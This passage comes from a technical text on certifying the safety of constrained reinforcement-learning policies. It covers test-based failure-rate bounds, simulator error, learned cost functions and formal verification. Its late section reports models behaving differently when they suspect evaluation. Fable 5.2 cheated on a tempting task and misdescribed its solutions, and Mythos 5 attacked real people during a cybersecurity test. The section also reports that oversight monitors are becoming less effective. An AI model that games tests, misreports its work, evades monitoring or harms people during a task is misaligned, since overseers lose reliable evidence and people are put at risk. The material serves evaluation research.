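$$(1-f)^n=0.05,\qquad f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

If none of 3,000 runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

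To certify a rate of one in a million, we need

$$n=\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})}\approx 3.0\text{ million}$$

runs without a failure. At one minute per run, that takes 5.7 years of continuous testing. Engineers can look for rare failures faster by deliberately creating difficult situations, but a search that finds none does not give this bound.

The formula assumes that we chose the policy before the test. If we instead test 20 fixed candidates for 3,000 runs each and select one with no failures, we can replace 0.05 with $0.05/20$, which doubles the bound to 0.2%. Gradient training has no such list of candidates to count, so it is simpler to test the trained policy on new runs.

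The runs must also be independent. If 3,000 runs use only 30 room layouts, and the layout alone decides whether the robot fails, the test amounts to 30 runs. The bound is then 9.5%, almost a hundred times higher.

### Wrong dynamics and missing situations

Running a simulator more times cannot reveal an error in the simulator itself. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s must stop within 45 metres. In the simulator, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 40 metres, so the policy passes. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres and crashes.

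It is useful to test how wrong the model can be before the policy fails. Here the break-even value is 4.44 m/s², 11% below the assumed one, so measurements on real roads can show whether the claim holds. For a complex robot, engineers can vary friction, mass and delay in the simulator, and compare its predictions with recorded movements of the real machine. These checks matter because a filter can have violations on the robot but none in simulation, as happened with the H1 humanoid described earlier.

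A clean test also applies only to situations like those tested. Suppose a car completes 3,000 daytime runs without a failure but will drive at night in 10% of its runs. The upper bound on its daytime failure rate is 0.1%, but the bound on its overall failure rate is about 10%, because the tests don't rule out failure on every night run. If the car fails in 5% of night runs, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%.

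One remedy is to divide the expected conditions into groups and compute a bound for each. Another is to keep whole types of situation out of training and use them for testing. Kwon and colleagues train their navigation policies with goals and hazards near the centre and test them with both near the edge. This tests whether the policies stay safe in one unfamiliar arrangement, but it gives no bound for others.

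### A cost function that misses the harm

A policy can meet its cost limit in every test and still do harm that the cost function does not count. This is a particular risk when a network learns the cost from human judgements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies costs learned from pairs of runs in which people mark the safer one. The usual Bradley–Terry model converts these comparisons into scores, which can rank every run correctly and still have the wrong average.

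Suppose nine runs out of ten cost 20 and the tenth costs 120. The average is 30, which exceeds the limit of 25. A learned model might score each run below the limit as −1 and each run above it as +2, with a learned limit of 0. It ranks and labels every run correctly, but its average score is −0.7, so the algorithm reports that the policy meets the constraint.

Li and colleagues argue that such errors are likely because real costs often have a long upper tail. For instance, a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit another. Their method pushes the scores of unsafe runs above a positive threshold. If the unsafe run in the example scored 10, the average would be +0.1, and the algorithm would correctly reject the policy. They prove that the method raises the scores of unsafe runs, but not that the average becomes correct, so the threshold still needs calibration against real costs.

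People can test any cost function by reviewing a random sample of the runs it scored as safe. If they find no harm in 300 of these runs, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the runs it scores as safe are harmful. The sample should come from the projected policy, since training may have moved the policy towards kinds of harm that the cost function misses.

### What formal verification adds

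Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region, including inputs that tests don't sample. For example, it can prove that a collision-avoidance network never recommends a turn towards a nearby aircraft within given ranges of distance and speed. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

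The difficulty comes from the number of cases. A ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is linear, and we can settle the question quickly with linear programming. But 300 units have up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of states.

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. If true is 1 and false is 0, then "at least one of $x_1,x_2,x_3$ is true" becomes

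$$1-\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2-x_3),$$

which a single ReLU can compute. Other units force the inputs to be 0 or 1, and the output adds up the satisfied conditions. Asking whether any input makes the output reach its maximum is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Practical verifiers avoid checking most combinations one by one, by computing bounds that rule out many at once, but the hard cases remain.

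*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes verification problems for networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Verifiers attempted these problems but did not necessarily solve them. The largest network is an image classifier, and some of its properties allow changes to only a single pixel. The control networks are much smaller. Those that certify the safety of control systems have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and those for aircraft collision avoidance have 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

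The meaning of "verified" also depends on the tool. One entrant returns high-confidence answers that are not proofs, and another gives only probabilistic guarantees in an optional mode for large networks. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one.

Even a valid proof covers only what the engineer wrote down. One competition problem concerns the stability of a drone controller and replaces the drone's real dynamics with a small network trained to approximate its motion. A proof about the controller and this network does not account for the approximation error. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times larger than the largest network in the competition, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply to verify it against.

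### Models that suspect a test

Unlike the brakes in a braking test, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the published results barely estimate the size or direction of this effect.

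An audit of 1,000 transcripts that finds no violations would normally certify an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate. If test awareness influenced 430 of them, only the other 570 are direct evidence of how the model behaves without it, and the bound rises to 0.53%. Even this bound applies only to the kinds of situation that the model did not treat as tests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When a line was added to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. If the limit were 16%, Fable 5.2 would pass with the added line and fail without it. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and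 peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions so plausibly that the cheating at first looked like a grader error.

A model's belief that a situation is artificial does not make its bad behaviour harmless. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such failures as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

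This weakens any safe set defined by test behaviour, including the learned polytopes described earlier. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, the training examples may contain none of the activations that lead to harm in ordinary use. Some of those activations may lie inside the learned set, where the projection leaves them unchanged. Developers can check for this by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and by scoring a random sample of real conversations with the same criteria.

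Monitoring during use can catch some violations that the tests miss. One common approach uses a second language model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. However, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this approach depends on are weakening in pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

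### What a claim of projected safety should report

Anyone who claims that a projection has made a policy safe should report:

- the space in which the projection works, such as actions, policies, weights or activations
- the true requirement, the surrogate set that replaced it, and the measured difference between predicted and actual cost
- the distance, including the order of the arguments if it is a KL divergence
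- how often the solver failed, stopped early or relaxed a constraint, and what the system did then
- violations in new runs that played no part in training or selection, with the number of independent runs, the upper bound on the violation rate, the worst run and the situations covered
- the same results with the projection switched off
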